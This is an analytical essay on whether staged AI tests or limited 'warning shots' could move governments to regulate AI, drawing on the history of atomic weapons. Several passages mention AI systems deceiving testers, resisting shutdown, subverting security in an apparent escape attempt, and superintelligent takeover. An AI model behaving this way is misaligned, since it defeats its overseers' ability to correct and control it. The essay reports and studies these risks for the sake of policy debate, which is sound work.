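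To judge whether an incident caused a response, we need to estimate how likely the response would have been without it. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that AISI would restrict internet access after its incident, and a 5 per cent chance that it would have done so that summer anyway. Someone who began undecided about whether the incident mattered should end up about 95 per cent sure that it did (0.90 / 0.95). Suppose also that senators were 90 per cent likely to propose AI bills in September if the incidents had moved them, and 60 per cent likely if they had not, because senators propose AI bills most years. The same person should end up only 60 per cent sure that the incidents moved the senators (0.90 / 1.50). These probabilities are guesses, but they show why a burst of legislation after an incident is weaker evidence of the incident's influence than it seems.

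Surveys could provide better evidence. For the Bikini tests, Cottrell's committee planned interviews both before and after the explosions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the AI disclosures of 2026, or an experiment on whether a demonstration changes which policies voters or legislators support. Researchers could have one group read about a staged test and another read about what happened to the software maintainer, then ask both groups which rules they favour, immediately and again months later. Koch and Wells used much the same method to study nuclear strikes.

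Such an experiment would detect shifts in opinion more reliably among voters than among legislators. With 1,500 voters in each group and opinion near an even split, chance alone would usually produce a difference of less than 3.6 percentage points between the groups, so a shift of five or six points would stand out. If all 100 senators took part, 50 in each group, that margin would be nearly 20 points. A demonstration could win over eight senators, enough to pass many bills, and the experiment would probably fail to detect the change.

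## How far the atomic case carries over to AI

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a private conversation with the head of a leading AI company, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The executive thought the best case was a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, because governments would then regulate AI. If the executive is right, the tests and near misses of 2026 could never have led to much regulation, however alarming they were.

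Russell told the story again in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, adding that the executive did not expect governments to act before such a disaster. Both outlets got the story from Russell, who did not name the man, so it is second-hand evidence of one person's opinion. Russell also explained that a chief executive who stopped releasing models when others did not would lose his job, which gives someone in that position a motive to believe that only a catastrophe could change anything.

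### Hiroshima, Chernobyl and the scientists

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the British research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) defend a more careful version of the same view. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and companies have made cooperation on AI nearly impossible. They think lasting rules may emerge only when a crisis makes doing nothing worse for politicians than working together. After Chernobyl, governments adopted nuclear safety norms and duties to share information. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they made banks hold more capital. Experts had understood both risks for years beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that a crisis guarantees neither progress nor good rules, and they expect those who have prepared for one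 to have the most say in what follows.

Studying only crises has the opposite weakness to studying successful bans, because it misses rules that governments made without a crisis, such as the protocol on blinding lasers. Chernobyl also happened in an industry that already had an international agency, founded in 1957, where governments could negotiate, and no agency with similar powers exists for AI.

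The historian Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, is even less hopeful than Chatham House. He puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 per cent, but he fears that even an "AI Hiroshima" would not unite people enough to deal with the danger, because companies would still be competing for profit, and the United States and China for power. The real Hiroshima partly supports his view, since it did not bring international control. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want governments to start building an international AI agency now, because they think the technology is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states.

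Other writers compare the scientists rather than the disasters. Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026) likens the AI researchers who are raising alarms to the Manhattan Project scientists, who knew the risks better than anyone but felt powerless to set limits. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (4 December 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. The events of June 1945 support both views. The Franck committee could not get a hearing, but the government listened to Oppenheimer's panel, which it had appointed and which recommended what it was already inclined to do. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates in Rome called for slowing the AI and nuclear arms races together, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

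These writers mostly have Hiroshima or the Manhattan Project in mind, not Franck's proposed demonstration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, comes closer to his idea by asking how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warning shots. In AI debates, a warning shot is a limited real incident that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it, so a controlled one would be much like an explosion in the desert. The agenda also asks which warnings would matter to which decision makers. The Scientific Panel skipped that question in 1945 when it judged a demonstration meant for an Allied audience by its likely effect on Japan.

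### Whether anyone would heed a warning

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments have already failed to act on a warning in an easier case than AI. In his 2022 post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he recalls urging fellow campaigners to use the COVID-19 pandemic to win a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more lethal. Soares expected this research to be an easy target, because the money was often public and only a few researchers wanted to do it. Yet governments kept funding it after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people. He concluded that they would not manage to restrain AI, where far more money is at stake and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

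People who replied to the post pointed out that governments had responded strongly to other threats, sometimes before anyone was hurt. Governments had repaired their computers before the year 2000, paid to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War and set up a system for tracking asteroids. A reader in Britain had found ministers fairly easy to influence during the pandemic. Another suggested that a warning might make the leading companies slow down without any new law, which is roughly what OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any has before.

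COVID is a weaker test than Soares makes it, because nobody has established whether laboratory research caused the pandemic. Politicians who wanted to leave the research alone could say that it had nothing to do with the deaths. After Hiroshima, by contrast, there was soon no doubt about what had destroyed the city. A staged demonstration may frighten people less than an accident, but its cause is harder to dispute because the people who run it know what they did and can do it again.

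Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, predicts that people would misread even a clear disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and fix it. An AI company whose model misbehaves usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

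They think warnings can be useful. They note that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban in the same way if people in government had prepared for it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point from its author's experience of taking ChatGPT as a warning at once, because of years already spent working out what a talking computer would mean.

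Some writers are more hopeful about what form a warning might take. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writers on AI safety were too quick to assume that catastrophe would come without one. Models are very good at some things and poor at others, so a model might try something dangerous and fail in public. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that an adequate warning would be a capable model caught subverting security in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. Milder incidents could be explained in too many other ways.

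History partly supports the advice to prepare. Bush and Conant's early work on inspection let the American government respond quickly to Hiroshima, but it did not get the Soviet Union to agree.

### What moved people in 1945

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied atomic diplomacy between 1944 and 1951 for lessons about technologies such as AI. They found that governments may seriously consider proposals that would normally look naive. In a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they write that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs help make this happen. But the support they describe for such proposals was often tenuous or cynical, and they think the 1946 talks failed for so many reasons that no single one was decisive.

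They list the bombings as a way in which 1945 differs from the present. The world had seen atomic bombs destroy cities, whereas a future technology may do no such visible harm before governments try to control it. But by their own chronology, the physicist Niels Bohr, Bush and Conant all reached radical conclusions before any bomb existed, because they understood what one would do. Bohr took his worries about an arms race to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August, and Bush and Conant wrote their memorandum in September.

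Proposals for international control became widespread only after August 1945. The public learned of the bomb and the deaths it caused in the same week, so nobody can tell from this record how much of the new interest came from horror and how much from learning that the bomb existed. A demonstration would also have revealed the bomb's existence. The existence of AI is already largely public knowledge. Hundreds of millions of people use it, so a test can surprise them only with something they did not know it could do.

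*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The response to Hiroshima was less unified than several of these works suggest when they contrast it with today's disagreement about the risks of AI. Most Americans approved of the bombing, and Stalin hurried to build his own bomb. People did agree that the weapon was enormously powerful, and a demonstration could largely have produced that narrower agreement.

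Hatz's main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because a difference can show why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. Evidence short of actual harm can prevent a disaster only if it reveals the danger to people who believe it, and enough of them then give something up in time. AI differs from the bomb at each of these steps.

### A test that shows part of the danger

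The explosion in New Mexico had nearly the same blast, heat and radiation as the one over Nagasaki, but there were no people beneath it. An AI test usually shows much less of what its designers fear. If a model deceives its testers in a laboratory, they still have to argue that a more capable successor would deceive people outside it, and that this would be disastrous. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI can seem subtle, dependent on theory or fantastic. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will not destroy a tenth of the planet. Sceptics have also often dismissed staged tests as artificial.

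Because a test of the present model is only indirect evidence about later ones, it should persuade an observer much less. The imagined witness of 1945 began undecided and became 91 per cent sure that the bomb was something new, after seeing an explosion that was ten times as likely if it was. Suppose that an AI test is just as good at showing whether the present model seeks control, with a bad result 50 per cent likely if it does and 5 per cent likely if it does not. Suppose also that the present model is only a rough guide to later ones, with a 60 per cent chance that it seeks control if later systems will be dangerous and a 40 per cent chance if they will be safe. A bad result is then 32 per cent likely if later systems will be dangerous and 23 per cent likely if they will be safe. An undecided observer who sees a bad result should end up only about 58 per cent sure that later systems will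 be dangerous.

AI tests provide weaker evidence about loss of control than an atomic test does about the bomb, but their evidence about hacking can be about as good. A model that breaks into a realistic practice network has shown the dangerous ability itself, much as a bomb set off on a test tower does, so the evidence doesn't depend on a theory about later models.

AI tests are also easy to repeat. AISI could run its July exercise more than a hundred times, then change the scenario and see what happened, whereas the Manhattan Project had only a few bombs. A sceptic who calls one test contrived can ask for another without the contrived element, so a series of AI tests is stronger evidence than any single test.

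### Taking the company's word for it

Allied delegates in the desert would have seen the bomb's power for themselves instead of taking an American's word for it. Even Simon Alexandrov, who was unimpressed at Bikini, had seen the explosion himself. The public learns of most AI results from companies reporting on their own products, and those companies may benefit from seeming powerful, careful or both. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the industry itself has imposed.

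A company with a financial interest in AI can still be right about its dangers, and some warnings cost the company money. OpenAI gave up income when it shelved a model it had planned to sell, which is better evidence that it believed its tests than a statement to investors would be. Warnings have also come from outside the industry. In July, Rudaw reported on the first assessment by a United Nations panel of 40 independent experts, who found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control and wrote that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

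For now, AI evidence is weaker than an explosion that anyone could watch, because it depends on companies. But outsiders could run a model themselves, which no delegate could have done with a bomb. A government that distrusted an American company could choose its own tests and watch the results, if the company or Washington gave it access. However, access can also give away the capability, as it could have done with the encryption findings.

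### A product that people want

American presidents gave up little from day to day by not using nuclear weapons. They kept the bombs and built thousands more, and the question of using them came up only in a war or a crisis. An AI company that holds back a model loses income every day and may lose its place to a rival. A commenter on Soares's post quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nuclear bombs "did not produce streams of gold". Zaidi and Dafoe write that more nuclear weapons bring a country little once it can be sure of retaliating, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage.

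*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nixon's decision on germ weapons fits this pattern because he still had nuclear weapons, and so does the quick response to the encryption findings, because replacement standards were ready. Nothing comparable could replace a general-purpose AI model.

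So restraint in building AI is less like the non-use of the bomb than like international control of it, which the destruction of two cities failed to bring about. Evidence of danger that stops short of actual harm is therefore less likely to produce such restraint. There is also less reason to believe that a disaster would be enough, since a government can be horrified by a technology and still refuse to let a rival have more of it.

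Some proposals for AI are closer to non-use. Amodei's proposed delay before companies use a new model to help build its successor would limit what they do with a model they already have. A company could accept that limit and keep selling its older products, as presidents kept their arsenals. The nuclear record is more encouraging about limits of this kind, although the line against using the bomb took years to become firm.

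AI companies also have customers, which the Manhattan Project did not. A hospital may refuse to buy an agent that ignores instructions, even if no law forbids its sale. A harmless test that reveals such a fault can therefore affect sales, which no bomb test could have done. This commercial pressure works best against faults that annoy or endanger the buyer, and poorly against abilities that the buyer wants but other people have reason to fear.

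### More companies and governments to persuade

For most of the late 1940s, Truman's refusal to use the bomb was enough to prevent its use, because no other country had one. Even later, only a handful of states held the weapons. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy relies on a well-defined set of techniques and on materials found in only some parts of the world. People can copy the software that AI relies on, and several companies in more than one country are building the most advanced systems.

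If ten AI developers saw the same evidence and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back would be about 60 per cent (0.95^10). In practice developers watch each other, so a company may hold back because its rivals do, or hurry because they do not. A demonstration can also spur rivals, as the Franck Report warned, by showing them that something is possible.

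*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race and concludes that a warning shot alone would do little to slow it. In a simplified version, two companies race for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Whoever wins, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each company 200. On average, the winner gets 100 − 20, or 80, and the loser gets −20. If a warning then convinces both that the disaster would cost each of them 1,000, the winner can expect 0 on average and the loser −100. Both are worse off, but winning is still worth 100 more than losing, so neither has less reason to try to win.

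The warning can even speed up the race. Suppose one company believes its own system has a 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 10 per cent chance. Before the warning, winning is worth 110 more to that company than losing, and after the warning it is worth 150 more. Each company may believe its own system is the safer one, and both will then hurry to finish before a rival they consider less careful.

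But in the same example, a warning could help. Suppose the companies could sign an enforceable agreement to develop AI slowly and safely, worth 20 to each. Before the warning, an even chance of winning the race is worth 30, so they would refuse to sign. After the warning, it is worth −50, so they would sign. The warning makes them want an agreement but doesn't make them keep it, so somebody else has to enforce it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion, that a warning shot works only if it leads to rules, such as outside liability, that change what the racers stand to gain.

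Because AI has many developers, evidence short of actual harm is less likely to produce restraint unless governments can enforce the limits it persuades people to want. They may have some ways to do this. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced computer chips much as governments control uranium, because few companies can make the chips. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and people can copy a trained model once it has leaked.

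With AI, as with the atomic bomb, a small number of people make some of the most important decisions. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, and she regards this concentration of power as dangerous. It also allows a test to work sometimes by convincing one person, as reports from Hiroshima convinced Truman. The comparison no longer holds once a company has released a model, because the harm then depends on what very large numbers of users do with it.

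### A disaster with nobody left to learn from it

The rest of the world survived Hiroshima and could study it. Doctors examined survivors, Hersey interviewed them, and governments had years to draw conclusions before either superpower could destroy the other. If the worst fears about AI are correct, the equivalent event would leave nobody to study it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system trying to take control would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop in time. Any useful warning would then have to come from a weaker system, and people could reasonably doubt that they could learn much about the stronger one from it.

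Evidence short of harm is more necessary for AI than it was for the bomb, because an AI disaster could leave nobody alive to learn from it. Someone who thought in 1945 that the world would learn restraint only from a destroyed city could at least expect survivors. Relying on a disaster to bring restraint in AI can work only if a limited disaster comes before an unlimited one. The first serious AI incident may well cause deaths only on the scale of an industrial accident or a cyberattack, but nobody has shown that smaller disasters will come first.

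The greater need for evidence does not make it more convincing. People who doubt that AI could kill everyone will see no special reason to act on a laboratory test, and no past event can settle the matter for them. They might still accept a rule against lesser dangers, such as hacking, which can be tested more directly. The executive who told Russell that another Chernobyl would be the best case was hoping for a disaster large enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from, and he had no way to choose its size.
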